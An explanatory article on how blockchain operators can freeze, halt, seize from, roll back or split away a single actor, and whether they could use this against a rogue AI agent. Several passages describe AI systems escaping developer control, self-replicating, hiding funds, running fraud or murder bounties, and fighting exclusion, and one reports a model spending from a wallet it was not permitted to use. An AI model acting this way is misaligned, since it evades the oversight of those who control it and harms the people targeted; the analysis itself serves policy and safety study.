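# Emergency hard forks and chain halts against specific actors on permissionless blockchains

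## How a blockchain can stop, exclude or reverse one actor

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and payments, and many computers each keep an identical copy. On a permissionless blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can open an account, send payments or help run the network without permission. Payments don't pass through a bank or company, so nobody has a bank's power to close an account, block a transfer or reverse a payment.

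Enough operators acting together can do all of these things, though, and on several networks they have, mostly after large thefts. They could use the same methods against a rogue AI agent, an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer or operator and pursues ends they did not authorise. Whether they would is up to them, but the software determines how each method works and, with some arithmetic, how many operators it takes.

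### Keys, blocks and operators

An account on a blockchain consists of an address, which is public and works like an account number, and a key, which is a long secret number used to produce digital signatures. To pay somebody, the holder writes a transaction ("move five coins from this address to that one"), signs it with the key and sends it to the network, where anyone can check the signature without learning the key. The Sui network's documentation page *Security* explains that addresses need no registration and that one user may have many of them. The software checks nothing about the sender except the signature, so whoever holds the key, whether a person or a program, controls the money.

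A node is a computer that runs the network's software, keeps a copy of the ledger and checks new entries against the rules. After checking a payment, a node stores it in a pool of waiting transactions and passes it on to other nodes (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022, *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance*). Some node operators then gather waiting transactions into a block. Each block contains a reference to the previous one, which links them into a chain. On Bitcoin these operators are miners, who qualify by using computing power ("proof of work"). On Ethereum, Solana and Sui they are validators, who qualify by locking up coins ("proof of stake"). The locked coins are the validator's stake and set its share of the vote.

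A validator can leave a payment out of any block she proposes. But validators take turns proposing blocks, and the payment stays in the other validators' pools of pending transactions, so the next proposer will probably include it with only a short delay. Keeping a payment off the chain takes a group of validators, and how large the group must be depends on the network's design.

### Rules that forbid and rules that permit

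Most interventions against a single actor change the rules that nodes enforce, and it matters a great deal whether the change tightens or loosens them. Bitcoin Core (2016), the project that maintains the dominant Bitcoin software, defines a soft fork as a change that only makes some formerly valid blocks invalid, and a hard fork as one that allows blocks the old rules would have rejected.

A rule that bans payments from address X is a soft fork. Nodes running the old software still accept the chain, because a block without payments from X is also valid under the old rules. Moving X's balance to another address without a valid signature requires a hard fork, because old nodes reject any block that contains such a transfer. Their operators have to install the new software or leave the network.

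### One hundred validators

Cosmos' *CometBFT Spec* describes consensus software for a family of proof-of-stake networks. Under its rules, a block becomes final once validators with more than two thirds of the stake have signed it. In a network of 100 validators with equal stake, a block needs at least 67 signatures.

If 34 of 100 validators switch off their machines, the remaining 66 are one short of the 67 needed to finalize a block, and the chain stops. The designers intended this. Any two groups of 67 validators share at least 34 members (67 + 67 − 100), so two contradictory blocks can both become final only if at least 34 validators sign both. Cosmos' *The 4 Classes of Faults on Mainnet* describes this as choosing safety over liveness. Such a chain halts when too many validators go offline, whereas a different design would keep running and risk two versions of the ledger.

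The same 34 can also shut out an account. If they refuse to sign any block containing a payment from X, such a block gets at most 66 signatures and fails. The turn then passes to another proposer, and the chain resumes once someone proposes a block without X's payment. Just over a third can therefore impose a freeze, provided the other 66 would rather drop the payment than go through repeated failed rounds.

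Confirming blocks under new rules requires 67 of the 100 validators. The effect on the other 33 depends on the kind of fork. After a soft fork, they continue much as before, because their nodes accept every new block as valid. If one of them proposes a block containing a forbidden payment, the 67 don't sign it and the block is not confirmed. After a hard fork, their nodes reject the first block that uses the new rule and remain stuck at the block before it. They cannot continue alone, because 33 signatures are too few to confirm a block. They can upgrade and catch up, or start a separate network by manually editing the validator list to include only themselves.

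If the validators split more evenly, with 60 on the new rules and 40 on the old, neither group reaches the required 67, and the chain halts at the first block on which they disagree. A contested hard fork on such a network therefore tends to halt the chain before it creates two chains.

Ethereum's validators keep adding blocks even when a third of the stake is missing, but those blocks do not become final. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the project's website, explains that the protocol then gradually drains the stake of validators who fail to vote with the majority. Once they hold less than a third of the total, blocks become final again. A group needs more than half of the stake to shut out transactions, because that share lets it decide which branch of the chain the other validators follow. With two thirds, it can also finalise whatever history it likes.

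### From a freeze to a split

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies emergency powers by how much of the network they affect and who may trigger them. The powers that can be used against a single actor range, in rough order of severity, from a freeze to a network split.

A freeze is a blacklist that validators' software checks before it processes a payment. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), for which the exchange's security lab searched the code of 166 blockchains, describes three places to keep such a list. Developers can write the addresses into the software and publish a new version, which every validator must then install. VeChain did this with 469 addresses after a theft in December 2019. Each validator can instead keep the list in a settings file on its own machine, so a freeze requires an edit and a restart but no new release.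 Sui works this way, and outsiders cannot necessarily read the list. The quickest method is to store the list on the chain, as HECO, a network linked to the Huobi exchange, did. Its administrator could add an address and every node would pick up the change without restarting.

Bybit counted 16 networks that can already freeze funds and 19 more that could do so with modest changes, though VeChain disputes its inclusion in the 16. The lack of a blacklist is therefore weak protection against a freeze, since developers can add one after the event.

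On Sui, validators vote on individual transactions as well as on blocks. According to Sui's technical documentation, they do not execute a payment that receives too few votes, even if it is in a confirmed block. Money in a frozen account stays there, and the owner can use it again if validators remove the address from their list of frozen addresses. The freeze covers only listed addresses, so it does not affect coins that were moved to an unlisted address beforehand.

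A chain halt needs no new rule at all. Operators simply stop, and on the network of 100 it takes 34 of them. A halt suspends every user's payments along with the target's, so its main use is to buy time for preparing something narrower. Getting going again is the laborious part. Anza's *Restarting a Solana Cluster*, a manual from the company that maintains Solana's main validator software, gives the steps:

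1. Operators compare records and agree on the last slot (Solana's unit of time for one block) that the network had confirmed.
2. They stop their validators and, if there is a repair to make, install new software.
3. Each makes a snapshot of the ledger as it stood at that slot, marked as a hard fork.
4. They restart and wait, without processing anything, until 80% of the stake is back online.

In theory, a Solana restart needs only two thirds of the stake. *SIMD-0046*, a proposal for automating Solana restarts, explains that the 80% threshold leaves a margin because some validators may crash or misbehave during the restart. If validators holding 80% of the stake never come online, the remaining operators agree on who is missing, build a new snapshot in which the missing validators' stake no longer counts, and try again. The software doesn't determine whom to exclude; the manual leaves that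 to "social consensus". The main announcement goes out on Discord, a chat service.

A seizure goes further than a freeze by moving the money. After a hacker robbed the exchange Cetus in May 2025, validators on the Sui blockchain froze two accounts the hacker controlled. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes a software upgrade that allowed one named address to act as the owner of those accounts. The permission covered only two transactions, one for each account, with their exact contents fixed in advance. Without the upgrade, every node would have rejected these transactions because neither bore the hacker's signature.

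Validators first voted on the seizure plan. More than half of the eligible stake had to vote yes or no, and yes votes had to outweigh no votes, so little more than a quarter of the stake could have approved it. In the actual vote, 90.9% voted yes. Sui needs validators with over two thirds of the voting power to produce blocks, so even after approval, a plan that passed narrowly could have failed if too few operators were willing to run the code.

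A rollback discards recent blocks and restarts the ledger from an earlier state. The procedure is nearly the same as for Solana's restart. Anza's manual tells operators to choose the latest confirmed slot so that no confirmed payment disappears. If they chose a slot from the previous afternoon instead, the restart would be a rollback. On the network of 100 validators, 67 must accept the earlier starting point for the restarted chain to run.

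A rollback differs from the other methods in the damage it does to everyone else. Suppose a user sent coins to an exchange after the point to which the chain is rolled back, sold them and withdrew dollars. The rollback returns the coins to the user, who still has the dollars, and the exchange bears the loss. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes the danger of this kind of cascade, in which businesses have tied real-world events to transactions that no longer exist.

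A blockchain splits when part of the community adopts a hard fork that excludes the actor and the rest keep running the old chain with the actor on it. Everyone who held coins before the split then holds them on both chains, except that the new rules can leave out the actor's balance. Ethereum split this way in 2016, after its community reversed the theft from an investment fund known as The DAO. A split requires no minimum number of validators. Any ten of the 100 validators could copy the ledger, delete the actor's account, write a new validator list and start their own chain, but it would be hard to get anyone else to use it.

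### Where computing power decides

Miners do not sign one another's blocks, so proof of work has no two-thirds count of signatures. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, made the longest chain the proof of what had happened. Nodes today follow the valid chain with the most accumulated computing work, so the decisive share is one half of the computing power rather than two thirds of the signatures.

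Suppose miners with 60% of the mining power want to shut out address X. They leave X's payments out of their own blocks and refuse to build on any block that contains one, since the other 40% would otherwise still get those payments into the chain. When such a block appears, the majority extends the block before it instead, and its greater mining power means its branch eventually overtakes the other. The rejected block becomes an orphan and its miner loses the reward. After a few such losses, the remaining miners have good reason to drop X's payments too. Dash's *Consensus Rule Changes* explains that nodes that never upgraded also follow the majority's chain, because its blocks are valid under their existing rules and it is the strongest chain.

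A rollback depends on the same race between branches and can be slow. One day of Bitcoin is about 144 blocks, at one every ten minutes. If miners with 60% of the computing power tried to erase a day, they would add six blocks to their branch for every four that the other miners added to the existing chain. They would gain two blocks every hundred minutes and take five days to catch up. With 90% of the power, they would take thirty hours. In the meantime, nobody could be sure which payments would survive.

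A group needs more than half of a network's computing power to control the chain reliably, but a smaller group can sometimes reverse a short run of recent blocks with luck and good timing. In September 2025 a mining pool called Qubic, which had been withholding blocks and releasing them at chosen moments, displaced 18 blocks on Monero. Protos' *Qubic voids over 100 Monero transactions with longest ever ‘reorg’* reported 118 voided transactions. The pool had earlier claimed to have 51% of the network's computing power, but later analysis put its share at 28 to 35%.

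Halting a proof-of-work network such as Bitcoin is much harder. If a third of Bitcoin's mining power went offline, blocks would arrive about every fifteen minutes instead of every ten until the software adjusted the mining difficulty. Because a proof-of-work chain can keep running with less mining power, a hard fork can easily split it, with those who do not upgrade continuing to mine under the old rules. However, a chain with fewer resources behind it is easier for an outsider to overpower, as *SoK*, a survey of blockchain governance (Kiayias and Lazos, 2022), points out. The survey cites attacks on Ethereum Classic, the chain that kept the old rules after Ethereum's 2016 split.

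### Who decides which chain is the real one

All of these thresholds concern operators, who can produce valid blocks under new rules even if nobody wants the coins in them. New software can change the rules, but people still have to be persuaded to treat the changed chain as the continuation of the original, with the old name and most of the old value. Most of those people are not miners or validators.

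Bitcoin Core deliberately omits automatic updates so that users must choose each new version themselves, which slows upgrades. According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, a study of how Bitcoin's rules change, the median node has historically taken about 40 weeks to upgrade. An emergency hard fork has to happen faster, so it depends on a smaller set of participants who can act quickly and whom others follow.

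The study uses the term "economic nodes" for exchanges, payment processors, custodians who hold coins for clients, and the firms whose servers connect wallet apps to the network. When a chain splits in two, an exchange decides which chain trades under the existing ticker symbol and whether to list the other under a new one. A wallet user sees whichever chain the provider's server follows. Large investors often have no direct say, because a custodian holds their keys. The prospectus of BlackRock's bitcoin fund gives the fund's sponsor "sole discretion" to determine which of several incompatible networks is Bitcoin.

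In 2017, miners with 84% of Bitcoin's computing power and several major exchanges backed the New York Agreement, a plan that included a hard fork to larger blocks. Users objected loudly, and traders heavily sold futures on the proposed coin. The sponsors gave up on the fork. By the arithmetic of the last few pages, 84% was more than enough to build the longer chain, but the fork also needed users and traders to accept the new coin.

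Persuasion can also make it possible to exclude an actor with enough validators to block the exclusion. An actor who controls 34 of the 100 validators can block any measure against itself as long as everyone else stays on that chain, but the others may leave. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, the last defence even against an attacker with two thirds of the stake is for honest validators to start a fork without the attacker's validators, destroy some or all of its locked coins, and count on exchanges and applications to follow. The guide says only that these would "presumably" prefer the honest chain.

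## Three views on whether a community would act against a rogue AI agent

Researchers and people in the crypto industry disagree about whether a network's operators, exchanges and users would ever use these powers on a rogue AI agent. Some hold that nobody can single out one user of a blockchain, or that doing so would be wrong. Others think communities drop that principle once enough is at stake. A third group gives reasons to doubt that the answer matters much, because an agent shut out of one blockchain can still use its computers and every other blockchain.

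### Networks cannot act, or should not

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) explains in detail why an AI agent with cryptocurrency might be impossible to stop. In the paper's running example, an agent has a crypto wallet and instructions to increase its holdings. The agent decides to launch a pyramid scheme and writes it as a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that takes in coins and pays them out by fixed rules.

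A bank would probably stop an agent that tried this with a bank account, because banks have to identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments, and they can freeze an account if the law requires it. Marino and Juels argue that blockchains have no such safeguards, and they trace the danger to four properties of the technology: sovereignty, immutability, pseudonymity and trustless exchange.

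They use "sovereignty" to mean that no institution controls a key holder's access to the money. They write at one point that accounts "can never be frozen", but elsewhere say that a government or any other party cannot halt transactions unless it gains control of most of the network's nodes, which is hard. This narrower claim is easier to defend because it allows for the freezes that operators have imposed on their own networks. Under it, an outsider who wanted a freeze could not simply order one, but would have to persuade a large number of independent operators, many of them abroad and some of them anonymous.

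Immutability means that confirmed entries stay on the ledger, so a payment normally stands even if it was a theft. Marino and Juels worry even more about smart contracts, because the pyramid scheme's code also stays on the ledger and can keep attracting victims long after somebody switches off the agent that wrote it.

The third property, pseudonymity, makes it hard to know whom to act against. Addresses carry no names, so investigators may be unable to connect the pyramid scheme with the agent, or even to tell that an AI is behind it. The pseudonymity case that most troubles Marino and Juels involves no visible crime. A rogue agent could trade coins quietly for months to build up funds. Its trades would look like everyone else's, so validators would have no reason to blacklist its address.

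Trustless exchange lets strangers do business without relying on each other's honesty, because a smart contract guarantees the payment. In the running example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians in a prediction market and then posts a contract that offers a bounty for killing them. The contract pays automatically once the killing is confirmed. The killer does not need to know that the employer is an AI, and shutting down the agent does not cancel the bounty. Trustless exchange also helps an agent make ordinary purchases, because a firm that sells computing power through a smart contract has no control over who buys it.

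Exchanges, cash machines and companies that hold keys for customers can still demand identification and refuse service, as Marino and Juels discuss at length. An agent could avoid these checks by choosing lax exchanges or by sending its coins through a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins to hide where each came from. It could also spend stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar and which more and more sellers accept directly. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them, but Marino and Juels point out that money launderers still use stablecoins heavily.

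An agent may not need a developer to give it a wallet. Marino and Juels think agents might learn to use blockchains on their own. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model paid fees on an Ethereum test network from a wallet it had no permission to use.

Most of the remedies Marino and Juels propose therefore have to be in place before an agent gets hold of money. They want developers to test agents for dangerous behaviour with cryptocurrency, cap their spending and require a second signature on their payments. They also suggest kill switches for contracts that agents write and better monitoring by wallets and exchanges, but not emergency action by a network's validators.

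In a closing section on "alternate views", the paper accepts that scholars have found limits to this supposed permanence. It mentions that a rollback has happened at least once on Ethereum and that some smart contracts contain "escape hatches", and it calls many of the opposing views reasonable. It does not discuss whether a community would carry out another rollback, or use one against an AI.

Other people, whose slogan is "code is law", would object to an intervention even if it were easy. The best known are the founders of Ethereum Classic, who kept the old chain running when most of Ethereum's community reversed the theft from The DAO in 2016. Their Declaration of Independence, published that year, accepts forks that repair faults in the platform itself but rejects forks that bail out a failed contract.

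They argue that The DAO's investors agreed to put their money under the control of a program, and the program paid out as its code allowed, however badly it was written. If a majority can overrule that result because it dislikes who benefited, then everyone's balance depends on the majority's approval, and the blockchain offers little that a bank does not. The power is also hard to limit to deserving targets. Validators who can freeze a rogue AI's account by adding a line to a settings file can freeze a dissident's in the same way, and a government that has seen them do it once knows whom to pressure.

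The founders of Ethereum Classic were thinking of a human thief, but their principle has no obvious exception for machines. People who want the software to keep checking only signatures would have to tolerate an AI agent's account like any other. Their objection also supports the claim that networks cannot act, because an intervention requires a majority, which is harder to assemble when more operators believe that intervention is wrong.

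### Immutability as a custom

Elem and Talmon draw nearly the opposite lesson from the 2016 Ethereum fork. They take it as evidence that people decide how immutable a ledger is when the stakes are high. Operators can always choose to run different software, so calling a ledger "immutable" means only that its community has so far refused to change it. That refusal is a custom, which can hold for years and then change quickly.

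Communities are also inconsistent about intervention, which Elem and Talmon call the immutability–intervention paradox. During a crisis, users often demand that somebody step in to protect them. Afterward, they see the same power as a back door through which a few insiders could interfere with anyone's money. Elem and Talmon think an emergency power can lower trust in a network, and with it the value of its coins, even if nobody ever uses it.

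They treat this loss of trust as an ongoing harm, and weigh it alongside how quickly the power would contain an attack and how much it would disrupt people who had nothing to do with it. A standing committee that can freeze accounts might suit a network that is likely to be attacked often and whose users don't mind a little central control. A slow public vote might be better for a network whose users highly value independence. Elem and Talmon check these calculations against a record of several hundred hacks, and hope that such calculations can replace arguments about ideology.

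Elem and Talmon also compare emergency powers on blockchains with those in constitutional democracies. A parliament can respond to a crisis by passing a special law with a time limit, or by declaring a state of emergency that gives the government powers it does not normally have. Sui's seizure of the Cetus hacker's coins resembles the special law, since it allowed only two particular transactions. HECO's permanent blacklist, which an administrator could extend at will, is closer to the state of emergency. Elem and Talmon warn that emergency powers tend to outlast their emergencies, citing Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. The usual safeguards require a government to act only as a last resort, in proportion to the threat, and with the aim of returning to normal.

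Another question in this literature, who gets to declare an emergency, bears directly on AI agents. Sometimes a measurable threshold can settle it. A large theft comes close, because anyone can see on the ledger that the money has moved. In other cases, probably including a rogue AI agent, people have to rely on an institution whose judgment they trust. The ledger doesn't show whether an address belongs to an AI, or whether that AI has escaped its developer's control. A company or a government would have to say so, and the validators would have to believe it.

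Elem and Talmon write about hacks, but supporters of their view can extend it to AI by arguing that the threat is greater. If communities have set immutability aside to recover stolen coins, they should be even more willing to do so against an agent that is spending its coins on cyberattacks or weapons. The operators and their families would be among the people at risk, which was never true of a theft from an exchange.

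The paradox also implies that if communities want intervention only in a crisis, they will tend to act after serious and visible harm. By then, they may have neglected or even removed the necessary tools. That would help the patient agent in Marino and Juels's example, which does nothing but trade until it is ready.

### One blockchain among many

Even a community that acted promptly might achieve little. Two sources give reason for this doubt, though they differ on how hard it is to stop an AI agent.

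*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a long survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a consortium of university researchers, published in June and revised in August. Juels, who wrote the pessimistic paper with Marino, is one of its two editors. In a chapter on common misconceptions, Allen and colleagues deny that a crypto wallet makes an AI agent any harder to shut down. Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026) listed that claim first among three industry promises that the survey rejects. Somebody who read only the survey's summary could easily get the opposite impression, because it warns that combining AI with cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents".

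The two statements are consistent because the authors use "unstoppable" for any autonomous agent that people cannot shut down. Such an agent may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools, but it does not need a wallet to be unstoppable. It needs to be able to keep running on machines that nobody hostile to it can reach. Somebody might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might break out of its confined environment and copy itself elsewhere.

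When they wrote, it was uncertain how close AI was to this. They cite experiments in which models made a working copy of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models could do many of the steps needed to spread to rented servers but failed to complete the whole sequence, often because identity checks stopped them. Those tests date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

The denial that a wallet makes an AI agent more autonomous rests on a distinction between two kinds of autonomy. An agent has what Allen and colleagues call intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following a script. A smart contract has execution autonomy, meaning that it keeps running even if someone tries to tamper with it or switch it off. Modern AI agents have plenty of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy, because their models run on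 servers that an administrator can turn off. A wallet adds neither kind. It lets an agent pay for things without a human approving each payment, but a bank could offer the same service.

On this view, an agent is hard to stop because of where it runs rather than where it keeps its money. Freezing its address on one network cuts it off from the coins there, but the program keeps running. The agent can quickly open another account on the same network or move to a different one.

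Allen and colleagues still think the money can do harm. They write that a decentralized setting has no equivalent of the company that runs an ordinary platform, which can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. People can't rely on an agent's reputation to warn them either, because an agent gets a bad one only after it has done the damage. Like Marino and Juels, they prefer limits set in advance, such as spending caps and automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it starts spending unusually fast.

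The law would be hard to apply to a rogue agent. Financial regulators have mostly supervised the businesses where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly may never use one. If no human is directing its payments, Allen and colleagues find it unclear whom a regulator would pursue. They leave how to detect and shut down unstoppable agents as an open research question. The survey's other editor, Giulia Fanti, hoped above all to identify such gaps for researchers and companies to work on, according to the announcement from the University of Bern (2026).

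Haseeb Qureshi, an investor at the crypto venture firm Dragonfly, is much less hopeful that a rogue agent could be shut down. In Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), a podcast interview from March, he describes an agent that signs up for an internet service with no identity checks and then wreaks havoc. The FBI would not know where to look for the server, and there would be nobody to put in jail. He says such agents "cannot be stopped" and considers it more or less inevitable that some will exist, living off spare resources in odd corners of the internet like plankton in the sea.

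Qureshi also thinks that agents already have the infrastructure they need. Asked which investments would profit from AI agents, he answers that there may be nothing special to buy, because agents are intelligent enough to use the same blockchains and financial services that people use. He expects them to use all of these. That would make a rogue agent harder to exclude, since it could move to another network if one network's validators acted against it.

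Qureshi argues that an independent agent could not sell its labour at a profit, because customers could buy the same model's work directly from the company that developed it. It could not make money from simple trading either, since large trading firms would already be running thousands of copies of the same strategy. That leaves crime, where an agent has an advantage over people because it never sleeps and cannot go to prison. But theft and fraud are also what has most often provoked networks to intervene. Although the agent Qureshi describes would be very hard to find, validators would be fairly likely to oppose it because it would live by crime.

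A single network might matter a great deal to an agent that runs on that network's own machines. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building crypto agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network whose machines can run programs in sealed sections of their processors. The partnership lets developers run the agent itself on the network instead of on a company's servers. Marino and Juels see this as a way for an agent to become impossible to take down. But the network's operators supply the agent's computers, so if enough of them agreed to stop, they could cut off its computing power as well as its money.

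### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact, and past interventions offer evidence on most of them.

1. Would the largest networks act at all? Bitcoin and Ethereum have the most operators to persuade and the most to lose from a reputation for meddling. Everyone in the debate can point to Ethereum's fork of 2016, but they disagree about whether it set a precedent or was an exception that its community would not repeat.

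2. Do smaller networks act reliably? They have fewer operators, and some have blacklists ready. An agent that can choose where to keep its money will look for the network least willing to use one, however, so a few that refuse could matter more than many that act.

3. Can any network act fast enough? Software can empty an account in seconds, while people have to notice the problem, agree on a response and install it.

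4. Can the target fight back? Marino and Juels picture an agent that hides, and Elem and Talmon concentrate on what the community does. But coins can carry votes, and an agent with enough of them, or with enough money to hire allies, could try to block a measure against itself.

5. Would an AI agent set off the response that a thief does? It might have stolen nothing and broken none of the network's rules. Even if it had, operators might not know that they were dealing with an AI, or might not trust whoever told them.

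6. Would exclusion hurt the agent? Losing access to one network could cost it a fortune or cause it a brief inconvenience, depending on how much it kept there, how easily it could move elsewhere and whether it needed the money to keep its computers running.

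## Bitcoin in 2010 and Ethereum in 2016

Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest permissionless networks, have both taken away money that their software had allowed someone to obtain. Bitcoin did so in August 2010, when the network was nineteen months old, and Ethereum in July 2016, days before its first anniversary. Only Bitcoin discarded blocks, although many accounts describe both episodes as rollbacks.

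### Half a bitcoin in, 184 billion out

Bitcoin's software counts money in whole units, 100 million to a bitcoin. In 2010 it made two checks on the amounts in a payment. No output (the amount going to one recipient) could be negative, and the outputs together could not exceed what the sender put in.

The flaw was in how the software added numbers. It stored totals as signed 64-bit integers, which can hold values up to 2^63 − 1, or about 9.2 quintillion. A sum above that maximum wraps around to the negative end of the range.

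On 15 August 2010, a miner added block 74,638, which contained a payment with half a bitcoin going in and two enormous outputs. A forum user, lfm, in *overflow bug SERIOUS*, posted both amounts in hexadecimal notation as 7ffffffffff85ee0. In ordinary numbers, the sum goes like this:

- Each output was 2^63 − 500,000 = 9,223,372,036,854,275,808 units, or about 92.2 billion bitcoins.
- Together they came to 2^64 − 1,000,000 = 18,446,744,073,708,551,616 units.
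- A signed 64-bit integer represents that total as −1,000,000 units, or −0.01 bitcoin.

Each output was just small enough to count as positive, and −0.01 is less than 0.5, so the payment passed both checks. The miner also profited from the error, because miners keep the difference between what goes into a payment and what comes out, here 0.5 − (−0.01) = 0.51 bitcoin. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* notes that 0.01 of that was newly created.

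The new coins totaled almost 9,000 times the 21 million that Bitcoin's design allows. Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) argues that somebody must have built the payment by hand, since no ordinary wallet would produce such amounts. NVD's *CVE-2010-5139* (2012), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw as an integer overflow that let attackers create bitcoins. The entry lists 0.3.11 as the first safe version of the software, although the fix came out in 0.3.10.

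### Fifteen hours

The timeline below draws on saved posts from the Bitcoin Forum (2010), the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's archive of messages by Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, and block timestamps.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August, 17:05 | A miner adds block 74,638 with the overflow payment |
| 18:08 | Jeff Garzik, a developer, reports a strange block |
| 20:39 | Gavin Andresen, another developer, posts a quick patch |
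| 20:59 | Nakamoto posts the first code for an official fix |
| 21:06 | Nakamoto asks miners to stop work |
| 22:58 | Nakamoto releases version 0.3.10 for Windows, and 38 minutes later for Linux |
| 23:54 | A miner running the fix finds a replacement for block 74,638 |
| 16 August, 02:16 | Nakamoto counts 14 blocks on the corrected chain |
| About 08:00 | The corrected chain overtakes the bad one |
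| 12:59 | Nakamoto announces that it has done so |

Andresen's patch rejected any output above 21 million bitcoins, and Nakamoto's also capped the total. The fix was a soft fork, so old nodes would accept a chain that obeyed it. But upgraded nodes rejected block 74,638 and every block built on it. Miners who installed the fix had to start again from block 74,637, almost seven hours behind, and build a longer chain than the miners who hadn't.

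Nakamoto asked people to stop mining because every new block on the bad chain meant the good chain would take longer to overtake it. One user, kencausey, replied that the community was "just too big and distributed now" for quick voluntary action, but within about three hours of the first release, more than half of the nodes connected to Nakamoto's own had upgraded.

Upgrading was awkward because everyone's copy of the ledger contained the bad blocks, and the new software could not yet remove them automatically. Nakamoto later explained that there had been no time to write that code carefully. Users had to delete their copies and download the ledger again, or start from an old copy that a user called knightmb kept on a web server. An upgraded node could also get stuck if it was connected only to nodes running the old version, so volunteers posted the addresses of a few nodes known to have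 the fix.

At 02:38, Nakamoto noted that the bad chain had recently reached block 74,678. It had added 40 blocks in about nine and a half hours and was still some 25 blocks ahead of the corrected chain. Over the next five and a half hours, it added only about a dozen more as its miners switched sides, while the corrected chain added almost forty. *Bitcoin Block 74,681*, on the corrected chain, is time-stamped 06:45. The corrected chain overtook the bad one at around block 74,689 according to Nakamoto, or at block 74,691 according to Bitcoin Wiki. Bitcoin Institute estimates that this happened about fifteen hours after the bad block. From then on, old nodes switched to the corrected chain automatically.

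The switch discarded roughly fifty blocks. Most users lost nothing, because their payments went back into the pool of waiting transactions and miners could include them again. Miners on the bad chain lost their rewards of 50 bitcoins a block, about 2,600 in all, which they could not yet spend. For a while, old nodes kept trying to put the overflow payment into new blocks.

Whoever made the payment lost the 184 billion bitcoins but got back the original half bitcoin, which has stayed unspent ever since, according to Bitcoin Wiki. Nobody blocked the address it came from, and the new rule would have stopped anyone else from using the same trick.

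Nakamoto wrote the rule, released the software and told users how to install it, and miners adopted it without a vote. Bitcoin Institute finds it paradoxical that a decentralized system needed a central authority to save it, and says the community adopted the patch without independent verification. The second claim is slightly overstated, because Andresen read and approved Nakamoto's code in lfm's thread and had already written a similar patch. But nobody proposed a different course, and no one in the 68-post thread argued for keeping the coins.

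### The DAO and its exit door

Ethereum's case was much more divisive. The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors sent it ether, Ethereum's coin, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. It raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million, in three weeks. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), which warned of problems in the fund's voting rules, called this the largest crowdfunding event in history and said the fund held 16% of all ether. Osterrieder's lecture slides (2025) give a peak of 14%.

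The fund's designers wanted to protect investors who disagreed with the majority. Any investor could "split" from The DAO and take her share of the ether into a new contract of the same kind, a child DAO. The function that did this worked in four steps:

1. It calculated the investor's share from her token balance.
2. It moved that much ether into the child DAO.
3. It paid her any rewards the fund owed her.
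4. It set her token balance to zero.

On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs when the money arrives. The attacker's program responded to the payment in step 3 by calling the split function again. The contract had not yet reached step 4, so it still had the attacker's full balance on record and moved the same share a second time. If the attacker's tokens were worth 100 ether, thirty such calls, each inside the one before, would move 3,000 ether before the contract cancelled any tokens. Programmers call this flaw re-entrancy and usually prevent it by updating the balance before making the payment.

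*Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), posted on the computer scientists' blog Hacking Distributed on the day of the attack, notes that an audit of Ethereum's software had already identified the general problem behind the flaw. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* reports that somebody proposed a fix on 14 June, three days before the attack, but the developers did not install it in time.

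The attack began on 17 June. LancerShield's *The DAO Hack* puts the loss at about 3.6 million ether, which fits The Block's figure of nearly a third of the fund. If The DAO held 14 to 16% of all ether, the attacker took between 4 and 5% of the supply.

The stolen ether was in a child DAO, soon nicknamed the Dark DAO, and the fund's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing ether during a new child DAO's creation period. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, an alert posted on the day of the attack, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) put the wait at about 27 days, until 14 July. Even then, the attacker could only begin the withdrawal process. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gives 21 July as the final deadline for a fork.

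This delay made what followed possible by giving the community about a month to argue, write software, find a fault in it and try something else. By contrast, an attacker who steals coins into an ordinary account can usually move them again within minutes.

The flaw in The DAO was still open, and the attacker had started targeting other investors who were splitting from the fund. Rather than wait, a group of friendly hackers exploited the same flaw to empty the fund themselves. They moved the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, into a contract known as the Whitehat DAO.

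### A freeze that failed

In the alert, Buterin also announced a proposal for a soft fork with "NO ROLLBACK". Miners would reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs. This freeze would give people time to discuss how to return the money. Buterin stressed that Ethereum itself was safe and that only The DAO was at fault.

Developers released the code a week later. Every step of a program on Ethereum costs its sender a fee, measured in "gas", and each block has a gas limit that miners can slightly raise or lower. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners could use this limit to vote. Supporters of the freeze would lower it from 4.7 million. If it was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days away, all miners with the new software would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted against it. Miners who never updated would count as votes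 against the freeze.

The freeze would have applied to every child DAO, including those of investors who had split off legitimately. Szilágyi proposed exempting the legitimate ones in a second release.

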